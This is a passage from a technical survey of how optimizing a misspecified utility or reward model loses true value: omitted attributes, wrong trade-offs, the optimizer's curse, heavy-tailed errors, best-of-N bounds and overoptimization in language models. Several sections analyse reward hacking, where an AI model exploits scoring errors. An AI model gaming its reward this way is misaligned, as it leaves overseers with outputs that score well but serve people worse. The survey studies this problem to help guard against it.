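Estimating that fraction requires a probability for each Û before the test. A natural choice is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that short computer programs can produce. In *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* (2026), Cross shows that these probabilities depend on the programming language, because program length does. A language could be designed so that every program prints one particular catastrophic function unless its first ten bits are all zeros, in which case the rest runs as in an ordinary language. This language can still compute anything an ordinary one can, but a random program yields the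 catastrophic function more than 99.9 percent of the time. Replacing that function with a harmless one and requiring enough zeros makes catastrophe as improbable as one likes.

A commenter on the post doubts that a simplicity prior suits learned functions. A function trained on a massive data set may be about as complex as the information in that data, and the commenter thinks it is unsafe to assume otherwise. The probability has to come from knowledge of how a particular training process behaves, which the theorems don't include.

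In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), who also built the three-state world, try another way to get a result about likelihood. They treat the true utility U as random and measure how many bits of information about it the agent's utility Û contains. If designers convey their wishes in a message of k bits, such as a data set of choices, Û can contain at most k bits of information about U. It may contain far fewer, so a large data set doesn't guarantee that Û contains much information about U.

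Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images rearranges the world into something unrecognizable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases. This definition is broader than that of Cross and colleagues, since an outcome can be catastrophic without being the worst one possible.

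Under certain conditions, virtually any fixed utility over outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply a prohibitive amount of information. Nearly all outcomes in these settings are close to worthless, so an agent that aims at the wrong one almost certainly produces a bad one. This result is stronger than showing that catastrophic utilities exist, because it shows that they are typical. How much it counts against a real system depends on whether outcomes are distributed this way and on how much of the information in the system's training data ends up in its utility function.

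### Attributes that share a budget

A spike is an error in one small place, whereas a utility function that omits something people care about is wrong almost everywhere. That error may stay hidden as long as nothing changes the omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when the agent changes it.

In one model, people want more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent them from having the maximum of everything. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's utility function leaves out at least one attribute and increases with each of the others.

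If the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. Otherwise, the agent could still raise Û by lowering an omitted attribute a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute that Û includes, so the optimization would not have settled. The agent lowers omitted attributes only to free these resources, not because Û rewards lowering them.

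How much people lose when an agent leaves out an attribute depends on the shape of their utility function. Suppose four attributes share 100 units of some resource, and the true utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts. The best split is 25 units each, for a utility of 4 × 5 = 20. An agent that leaves out one attribute gives the other three 33.3 units each, for a utility of 3 × 5.77 = 17.3, a loss of about 13 percent. If the true utility is a sum of logarithms instead, the attribute with zero units contributes minus infinity, and the loss has no limit.

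| Attributes left out | Loss, linear utility | Loss, square roots | Loss, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0% | 13% | No limit |
| 2 of 4 | 0% | 29% | No limit |
| 3 of 4 | 0% | 50% | No limit |
| 1 of 100 | 0% | 0.5% | No limit |

With linear utilities, a unit is worth the same whichever attribute it goes to, so the attributes are perfect substitutes and omitting one loses nothing. With square roots, a missing attribute matters less the more attributes there are. With logarithms, every attribute is essential, and even 99 others can't make up for a missing one. Yudkowsky's claim that losing one dimension of value ruins the future fits the logarithmic case, and someone who doubts the claim can be read as doubting that people's values are logarithmic.

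A floor above zero on the omitted attribute limits the loss even when utility is logarithmic. If the agent can't push the attribute below 1 unit, regret is about 2.4. With a floor of 0.01 units it is about 7.0, and with a floor of a millionth of a unit it is about 16.2. Each tenfold drop in the floor adds about 2.3 to the regret.

### The exact condition for unlimited loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove which combinations of values and resources behave like the logarithmic case. Ignoring the floors for now, the condition is that for every level of true utility u, the set of affordable states with utility at least u is compact, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to states that are unaffordable or have true utility below u.

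The condition holds exactly when, for every u, every increasing Û that omits at least one attribute, and every attribute it omits, fully optimizing Û lowers the true utility to u or below if that attribute's floor is low enough.

The logarithmic example meets the condition when we measure each attribute by the logarithm of its units. Suppose people insist on a total of at least 0, so the four amounts multiplied together must be at least 1. None of them can exceed 100, so none can be below a millionth. The acceptable states therefore lie in a limited region, and an agent that reduces an omitted attribute far enough always leaves it. With square roots, an attribute with no units contributes 0 instead of a huge negative number, so reducing an attribute to nothing can't cause unlimited loss.

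The condition fails when trading one attribute for another stays worthwhile no matter how much is traded. Suppose people's utility is x + 2y, a unit of x takes the same resources as a unit of y, and the agent counts only y. Then each unit the agent moves from x to y makes people better off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check, though stricter than necessary. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, it requires each attribute to have diminishing returns that tend to zero, costs and benefits that don't depend on the levels of the other attributes, and a cost per unit that never falls below some fixed amount.

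Their content recommendation system is a mild case. The true utility is the sum of its four attributes, whose squares can sum to at most 100. This is the square-root example in other units. An agent that counts only two of the attributes ends with a true utility of about 14.1 instead of 20. In their simulation, the true utility first rose, then leveled off and fell below its starting value. This happened with every pair of attributes they tried.

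### Changing the agent's utility along the way

True utility rises before it falls, which suggests a remedy. Suppose the four attributes start with 70, 10, 10 and 10 units, and the agent ignores the first, moving its units equally to the other three. If true utility is the sum of the attributes' square roots, it starts at 17.9 and reaches its maximum of 20 when each attribute has 25 units. The agent keeps moving units past that point, and true utility falls to 17.3 when the first attribute reaches zero.

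Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore let people replace Û at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the agent might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. In that worst case, the best plan is to switch it off immediately. So they assume an efficient agent, which changes no attribute more than its goal requires.

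People can then use sensitivity, the gain in true utility per unit of resources spent, to choose which attributes the agent counts. If it counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which in the example are the three with 10 units, its first steps are sure to increase true utility. People have to step in before the ranking of sensitivities changes, which happens when those three reach 25 units each. According to the newsletter, frequent updates matter here even if every change the agent makes is reversible.

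The timing matters less if the agent can also hold omitted attributes fixed. People can then include only the most and least sensitive attributes in its utility function, wait until it has balanced them, and choose a new pair. Starting again from 70, 10, 10 and 10, the agent first splits 80 units between the first two attributes, leaving 40, 40, 10 and 10. It then balances the first with the third, and the second with the fourth. After these three rounds, each attribute has 25 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to a best state if U is concave and the resource constraint is convex.

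Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this assumes away the original problem. People leave attributes out because they can't measure them. To choose the right pair in each round, they would need to measure every attribute and how much it matters at that moment, and the agent would have to keep unobservable things constant. Neth prefers the cruder rule of stopping when things get worse and then trying a better Û. Even that requires people to notice that true utility is falling and to know that the agent is the cause.

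### When omission does harm

Neth also criticizes the compactness condition itself, first because it doesn't establish that anyone will be worse off. In Neth's example, people value the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, so each additional unit of an attribute doubles its share of that limit. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty.

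The compactness condition holds here. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, the agent lowers their total from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, the agent raises the total from 4 to 4.25. In the second case, the floor on beauty keeps the loss small enough for the gain in happiness to outweigh it. The theorem guarantees harm only when the floors are low enough, and it doesn't establish whether real floors are that low.

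The condition also rules out any true utility with a lowest possible value, although omitting an attribute can do harm in that case too. In the logarithmic example, replacing the sum of logarithms with the product of the four amounts leaves the ranking of all allocations unchanged, so the agent's choice ranks equally low under either function. But the product can't fall below zero, so the compactness condition fails and the loss goes from unlimited to 100 percent.

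The two functions differ in the attitudes toward gambles they represent. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse any gamble with even the slightest chance of leaving an attribute at zero. A ranking of guaranteed outcomes alone can't support the claim of "unlimited loss", because that claim depends on preferences this extreme.

Neth proposes two conditions that depend only on rankings. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that in every best state at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Fully optimizing Û sends all omitted attributes to their floors, so the agent can't reach a best state and regret is positive. The second, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every state with this attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. When this condition holds, the agent leaves people worse off than if they had never switched it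 on.

In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, and the regret is 2.39 either way. Actual Balance holds only for the start with 3 of each, where the agent leaves people 1.75 worse off than if it had done nothing. From the other start, it leaves them 0.25 better off. Neth suggests comparing the regret with the resources needed to find out and maximize the true utility, which is worth doing if those resources are worth less than 2.39 units of utility.

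These conditions are more plausible than compactness, but they guarantee less. Both can hold when the loss is tiny, as when one attribute of a hundred is missing and utility has a square-root form. Like the original theorems, they describe only the end point of optimization, not how soon the harm begins.

### All the attributes, traded off wrongly

Neth also objects that leaving attributes out is only one way for a utility to be too simple. An agent might count everything people care about but add it up crudely. Cross and colleagues study this case. Any Û passes their test if it is continuous and increases with every attribute in U, so the agent always prefers more of each attribute. Only the rates at which it trades one attribute for another can be wrong.

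Such an agent ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible states are bounded, a Û that drives the true utility to η or below can pass this test exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. The hard part of the proof is showing that every frontier point, however lopsided, uniquely maximizes some Û that rises with every attribute.

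Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. With a fixed budget, cheaper ingredients mean more meals and less satisfaction. Every point on the curve between the two extremes is some such agent's favorite. One of these points is the maximum number of meals with no satisfaction at all, even though the agent values satisfaction. (Real values include more than two attributes. As the companion post remarks, this agent might also fund the robbery of a richer restaurant.)

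The example of four attributes sharing 100 units shows how harmful a wrong trade-off can be. The true utility is again the sum of the attributes' square roots.

| Agent's utility | Units per attribute | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.0 | 0% |
| Square roots, first one counted double | 57, 14, 14, 14 | 18.9 | 6% |
| Square roots, fourth one left out | 33, 33, 33, 0 | 17.3 | 13% |
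| Linear, weights 1, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 | 50% |

The agent in the last row includes every attribute and weights them almost equally, yet it does more harm than the agent that leaves one out. It ignores diminishing returns, so it puts everything into whichever attribute has a slightly higher weight. An agent that accounts for diminishing returns can get a weight wrong by a factor of two and lose only 6 percent. A complete list of what people value therefore protects them less than it seems to, unless the agent also accounts for their wanting some of everything.

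Counting every attribute does rule out the worst result in most worlds. The agent in the last row ends with half of the best possible utility, while the worst state, with zero units of every attribute, would give none. Cross and colleagues show that a Û that counts every attribute can be fully catastrophic only if the world contains a state that, compared with any other state, is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. They consider such worlds possible but unnatural. They consider it equally unnatural for a world to make every wrong trade-off harmless, as happens when every attribute can reach its maximum at once.

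## How the number of options amplifies error

The 2δ bound does not depend on the number of options because it applies only when no option's error exceeds δ. Usually people know at best the size of a typical error. Each option's score is its true utility plus its own error, and the more options an agent compares, the more likely one of them is to have a very large error in its favor. In this section, we assume that the agent compares all N options and picks the one with the highest score.

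### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three options all have a true utility of zero, and each score has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Even if every score is unbiased, the winner's score is probably too high, because picking the highest score favors options with positive errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

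Here the agent overrates the option it picks but has no regret, because all three options are equally good. The table shows what happens when their true utilities are evenly spaced instead.

| Gap between neighboring options | Average overrating of the winner | Chance of picking the best | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

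The overrating figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes a simulation error. The original paper reported an overrating of only 0.22 at a gap of 1. The regret column follows from the same assumptions. Regret is highest at an intermediate gap because a wrong choice loses little utility when the options are nearly equal and is rare when they are far apart.

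Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which moves each score toward the value expected before seeing it. If true utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and errors have a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate of an option's true utility is its score divided by 1 + σ². When σ is the same for every option, this removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice or the regret. The adjustment can change the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others.

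### How fast overrating grows

For N equally good options with independent normal errors, the winner's average overrating is σ·z_N, where z_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. A formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives it exactly:

z_N = N ∫ x · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. A common approximation is √(2 ln N).

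| Options N | Exact z_N | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The approximation σ√(2 ln N) for the average largest error is 39 percent too high for ten options and 8 percent too high for a million. It is always an upper limit on that average. For any positive t, the largest error is at most 1/t times the logarithm of the sum of e^(t·error) over all options. That sum averages N·e^(t²σ²/2), so the largest error averages at most (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. Setting t = √(2 ln N)/σ gives the limit σ√(2 ln N). This derivation doesn't depend on the errors being independent, so the limit also holds for correlated normal errors.

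Overrating therefore grows slowly. Going from a thousand options to a million makes it only 1.5 times as large.

### Errors that compound over steps

In sequential problems, the curse can strike at every step. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, studied Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. After an action, the program sets its estimate to the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in the next state. Suppose the next state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −δ and δ. The new estimate is then too high by γc on average, where

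c = δ(m − 1)/(m + 1).

With two actions, c is δ/3, with five it is 2δ/3, and as the number of actions grows it approaches δ. Unlike normally distributed errors, these errors cannot exceed δ, so adding more actions eventually changes c very little.

Adding steps does increase the error, because each update builds on estimates that earlier updates have inflated. If the actions are equally good in every state, the excess grows toward γc/(1 − γ). For δ = 0.1 and five actions, that is 0.6 when γ = 0.9 and 6.6 when γ = 0.99. Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot whose largest reward was 1, and with one type of neural network the estimates were often too high by 10 or more.

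This excess can reverse the ranking of states because it varies from state to state. Suppose a robot next to its goal can earn a reward of 1 by entering the goal. One step farther back, the correct value is γ, but the inflated estimate is γ(1 + c). If γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 in the example, the estimate exceeds 1 and the robot prefers to be farther from the goal.

A low γ creates a different problem, because it makes the values of distant states too small to tell apart. Thrun and Schwartz calculate, under pessimistic assumptions, how large δ can be before learning should fail even with the best γ. For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each, the limit is 0.00943, less than 1 percent of the reward at the goal. Allowing unlimited actions lowers it to 0.00628, while lengthening the path to 1,000 steps lowers it to 0.00055.

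Evidence suggests that this overrating causes regret in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) examined DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Its value estimates were consistently higher than what its policies earned, and in two games its scores dropped when the overestimates grew sharply. They changed the program to use one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it, so that an error that makes an action look too good in the first set no longer inflates its value. The estimates became more accurate, and the program scored much higher in several games.

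### The share of true utility lost

To find the regret from a single choice, suppose true utilities are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and errors are normal with a standard deviation of σ and independent of true utility. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the winning score averages z_N·√(1 + σ²). Dividing by 1 + σ², as in the Bayesian adjustment, gives the winner's average true utility, z_N/√(1 + σ²). The best option averages z_N. The share of the achievable gain that the agent loses is therefore

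1 − 1/√(1 + σ²),

where the gain is measured against a random pick. N has dropped out. The loss is 0.5 percent for σ = 0.1, 11 percent for σ = 0.5 and 29 percent for σ = 1. For small errors it is about σ²/2, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

| Options N | Best true utility | Picked with σ = 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

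Regret grows with N, but so does the true utility of the agent's choice. An agent that chooses among a million options has three times the regret of one that chooses among ten, but people are still better off with it.

The score becomes a worse guide to true utility among the highest-scoring options. With σ = 1, its correlation with true utility is 0.71 over all options but about 0.2 among the highest-scoring millionth. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign because true utility keeps rising even as the correlation falls toward zero.

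### When very large errors are common

The outcome changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, look at options whose score exceeds some threshold and let the threshold rise without limit. They prove two results for errors that are independent of true utility:

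- The average true utility of these options falls back to that of a random pick if the error is subexponential and true utility has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential means roughly that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. "Sufficiently lighter" means that the ratio of the two tails still goes to zero after multiplying it by t^p, for some p above 1.
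- The average true utility rises without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the error's tail shrinks so fast that P(error > t + 1)/P(error > t) goes to zero. Normal errors meet this condition.

Exponential errors meet neither condition. If true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential with a mean of 0.1, the average true utility of the selected options levels off at about 0.9 as selection gets stricter.

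The following table compares two kinds of error with the same standard deviation, 0.87. One is normal, and the other follows a power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. True utility is standard normal in both cases.

| Options N | Best true utility | Picked, normal errors | Picked, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
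| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 0.04 |

With ten options, the two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. With a million, the largest power-law error is typically above 100 and far larger than the second largest, while the true utilities span only about 10 units. An agent with power-law errors then in effect picks the option with the largest error, which is no better than picking at random. People would be better off limiting it to ten of the million options.

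The effect of choosing from more options depends on how the error's tail compares with that of true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if both follow power laws and true utility has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide to the top options. For true utility spread evenly between 0 and 1 and power-law errors, they offer a rough rule that selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can do harm, where ρ is the correlation between score and true utility. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is high enough to select the top 14 percent but no smaller share. Selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too strict in other settings. In an example where true utility also had a power-law tail, the rule would have put the danger point near the top 1 in 256, but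 serious harm began only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the harmful case is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. One reason they give is that nobody can write down the true utility, so nobody can measure the tail of the error. This supports caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. They also argue that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the score ignores, which is a reason to expect large errors but doesn't establish how often they occur.

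Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's text. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and only one test, on random text, was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors also have light tails. But 16,000 samples are too few to show much about one-in-a-million events, and there are more than 10^2000 possible texts of the length they studied.

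### Errors that depend on true utility

All the results so far about the share of true utility lost assume that errors are independent of true utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. If true utility has a variance of 1 and its covariance with the error is v, they find that each unit of score brings

(1 + v)/(1 + σ² + 2v)

units of true utility on average when both are normal. As long as the error varies less than true utility (σ < 1), this is positive for any possible v, so more options still help. If σ = 2 and the correlation between error and true utility is −0.75, it is −0.25, and the top scorer among a million options has an average true utility of −1.7. People could easily detect such a bad score, though, since it is negatively correlated with true utility even on ordinary options.

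Other kinds of dependence are harder to detect. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, errors average zero at every level of true utility and have light tails. True utility is standard normal. Mediocre options, with true utility between −1 and 1, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. An excellent option with a true utility of 4.5 scores 4.5, but among a million options many mediocre ones score higher by luck. Kwa and colleagues state that average true utility tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. The limit should be 1, since options near the top of the mediocre range need a smaller error to reach a high score, but either way the agent passes over all the excellent options.

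Selection does the most harm when the worst options have the heaviest error tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a case where errors have the same mean and variance at every level of true utility, but a heavier tail where true utility is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average true utility of the selected options falls without limit. In a similar case from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true utility can't go below zero, and large errors mostly belong to options whose true utility is near zero. The average then tends to zero, faster when the error's overall tail is lighter. By contrast, when errors are independent of true utility, heavier tails do more harm.

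El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions change the user's taste. The score used to pick the system gave the user's original taste the same weight as 50 past recommendations, while the true utility gave it the same weight as 5. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between score and true utility was 0.8. The best version had a true utility of 56,539, but the one with the highest score had only 986, a loss of 98 percent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top scorer can be far worse than the best option even when the correlation is 0.8.

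### Too many options to score separately

An agent with a huge action space can't store a separate score for each option, so it describes options by features and learns how much each feature is worth. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) study how much utility such an agent loses. They assume that some weighted sum of d features matches the true utility of every option to within δ, but that the agent has to learn the weights by checking the true utility of some options.

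They prove that about 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen checks are enough to limit the loss to just over

2δ(1 + √(2d)),

however many options there are. For d = 100 and δ = 0.01, this means about 630 checks and a loss of at most about 0.30. An agent that already knew the right weights would lose at most 2δ, or 0.02. The factor √(2d) appears because the agent fits its weights to a few options and then applies them to all the others. Each checked option can deviate from the weighted sum by up to δ, and in the worst case these deviations push the estimate for some unchecked option off by δ√(2d).

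Avoiding the √d can require the agent to check exponentially many options. A high-dimensional space can contain exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Suppose each option's features point in one of these directions. The weights that give one option a value of 1 then give every other option a value close to 0. A world in which one option is worth 1 and all others exactly 0 therefore fits the features to within δ, whichever option is the good one. The agent has to check about half the options on average to find it.

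With 1,001 features, about 7,800 checks are always enough to limit the loss to about 91δ, but guaranteeing a loss below 2δ can take at least 19 trillion checks. These are worst cases, but the features that cause them are not especially contrived, since random directions often cause them too.

Lattimore and colleagues point out that the √d factor doesn't appear when a program only predicts the values of randomly drawn options, because its average error stays near δ. A test on random options can therefore miss errors that matter to a maximizer. When the agent learns a policy over many steps, the loss can be of order δ√d/(1 − γ)².

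### Longer plans and more tools

An agent with b choices at each of L steps has b^L possible plans. With ten tools and six steps, that is a million plans. Doubling the tools gives 64 million, while doubling the steps gives a trillion. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), a set of lecture slides, puts a game of Go at about 200 moves with about 200 choices each, which would make roughly 10^460 sequences of moves.

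Plans that share steps also share errors. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of its steps' scores, each choice at each step has its own normal error with standard deviation σ, and all choices are equally good. The winning plan is then overrated by L·σ·z_b on average, where L is the number of steps, b is the number of choices at each step, and z_b is the expected maximum of b standard normal draws. With ten tools to choose from at each step and σ = 0.1, this is 0.92 for six steps and 1.85 for twelve. If the choices' true utilities instead vary and are also normally distributed, the agent loses the same share of the achievable gain at any plan length.

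Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that evaluation becomes less complete as an agent gains tools. They assume that every tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that each pair in a fixed share α of all pairs of tools adds at least one more. An agent with T tools then has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 aspects to check. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of aspects that developers can check tends to zero as T grows.

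The arithmetic is right, but it may not matter until there are many tools. If α = 0.1 and the budget allows ten checks per tool, developers can check every aspect with up to 181 tools. With 1,000 tools they can check about 20 percent of the aspects, and with 10,000 about 2 percent.

The conclusion also depends on α staying fixed as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang reject α = 0, arguing that combining tools would then be pointless. But if each tool interacts with only five others, combining them is still useful, and there are only 3.5 aspects per tool. A budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can then keep up with the number of aspects.

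Whether a single overall score for a run is good enough depends on how accurate it is. Wang and Huang dismiss such scores, arguing that a single number covers only one dimension out of many. But in their own model, true utility is a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects, and an agent that maximized exactly that sum would have no regret.

Wang and Huang also conclude that the harm grows without bound as coverage shrinks. This conclusion rests on their first proposition, which proves only that some loss exists. In their model, the loss can instead shrink as coverage does. Suppose all aspects matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the agent values checked aspects twice as much as unchecked ones. The agent then loses 5.7 percent of the best possible result when developers check a third of the aspects, but only 0.5 percent when they check 1 percent, because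 fewer checked aspects draw effort away from the rest. Wang and Huang have not tested their claim experimentally, but they suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring how well it does on aspects that nobody scores.

A stronger reason to worry about new tools is that the agent may score the options they add less reliably. Suppose all errors are normal and independent of true utility. An agent has 1,000 familiar options with σ = 0.1, and the one it picks has an average true utility of 3.2. A new tool adds 1,000 options that are just as good on average but have σ = 2. Their scores vary much more, so the highest score almost always belongs to one of them, and the average true utility of the agent's choice drops to 1.4. Smith and Winkler's adjustment would prevent the drop by dividing the familiar scores by 1.01 and the new ones by 5, but only if someone knows how unreliable the new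 scores are.

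## How stronger optimization amplifies error, and what limits on it buy

The agent in the last section compared every option. When developers instead limit how far an agent can move from its base distribution, its regret also depends on how strongly it optimizes.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N base samples. For a language model, the samples are answers to the same question, and a reward model serves as Û and scores them. N now counts samples instead of options. N = 1 means no optimization, and a larger N means stronger optimization.

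To derive the formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-N, describe each answer by its rank u, the share of base samples that score below it. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below u only if all N ranks are, which has probability u^N. Its density is therefore N·u^(N−1), the form that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses. This density is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer with rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, and ln u averages −1/N for the winner, so

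KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

If answers can tie, the divergence is lower, so in general the formula is an upper bound.

### Two laws of amplification

The factor N·u^(N−1) is highest at u = 1, where it equals N, so selection can't make any answer more than N times as likely. The same limit follows more directly from the fact that the system can return an answer only if it appears among the N samples, and the probability of that is at most N times the probability of drawing it once.

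The coverage factor C is the largest ratio between how often the agent picks an option and how often the distribution used to check Û produces it. If developers check the reward model on base samples, C is at most N for best-of-N.

Let e(x) = Û(x) − U(x) be the error on answer x, p(x) its base probability and q(x) its probability after optimization. Since q(x) never exceeds C·p(x),

Σ q(x)·|e(x)| ≤ C · Σ p(x)·|e(x)|.

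Optimization can therefore multiply the average error by at most C. If the average error on base samples is 0.001, it is at most 0.01 under best-of-10, but it could reach 1, the whole scale, under best-of-1,000. Optimization never lowers the expected Û, so it can lower expected true utility by at most C + 1 times the average error on base samples.

This limit is nearly exact when the errors are rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score, and all other scores are correct. Best-of-10 returns a worthless answer 1 percent of the time, best-of-100 9.5 percent, and best-of-1,000 63 percent.

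Developers who know the root-mean-square error on base samples can use a better limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error after optimization is at most that root-mean-square error times the square root of the average of q(x)/p(x) over the agent's picks. For best-of-N, this multiplier is N/√(2N − 1), or about √(N/2).

The second law applies to errors with normal-like tails. Assume that errors average zero on base samples and that e^(t·error) averages at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every positive t, as it does for normal errors with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality limits t times the average error after optimization to the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the base average of e^(t·error). Dividing by t gives

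average error after optimization ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2,

and setting t = √(2·KL)/σ turns the right side into σ√(2·KL). The bound on the largest of many errors in the last section had the same form, with ln N in place of the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same argument to bound the gain in true utility, so optimization can raise both the gain and the error at most in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

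| Samples N | KL divergence (nats) | Multiplier of the average error | Multiplier of the root-mean-square error | Multiplier of σ, normal-like tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,000 | 22 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 1,000,000 | 707 | 5.1 |

For a million samples, the limits range from 5 to a million. The most favorable limit requires knowing how the errors behave in the tail, where base samples provide the least evidence.

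### A rare answer with the highest score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a language model that can give only three answers. Each answer's score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent a spurious feature that raters happened to reward.

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
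| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score looks reliable on base samples. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and a developer who checks ten answers has an 82 percent chance of not seeing a rare answer that the score misjudges.

Gans works out what happens when training shifts the model toward high scores, but best-of-N is easier to follow. The system avoids the rare answer only if none of the N samples contains it, which has probability 0.98^N. It returns the mediocre answer only if all samples are mediocre, which has probability 0.49^N. The mean quality is therefore

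0.4 + 0.5·0.98^N − 0.3·0.49^N.

| Samples N | Chance of returning the rare answer | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

Quality rises up to four samples because the system returns the mediocre answer less often. By then it rarely returns that answer, so further samples mostly raise the chance of returning the rare one, which lowers quality. With 19 samples, the system does slightly worse than with one.

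*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives conditions under which true reward changes direction at most once as optimization grows stronger. It can rise and then fall, as here, or fall and then rise, which the paper calls "reward grokking". So a developer who sees quality drop at small N can't be sure it will keep dropping.

### Overoptimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for experiments on this problem in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could measure the true reward of any answer. They trained other reward models on the gold model's judgments and optimized against those proxies. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold reward rose like the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off or fell. In the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied the effects of misspecified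 rewards more broadly.

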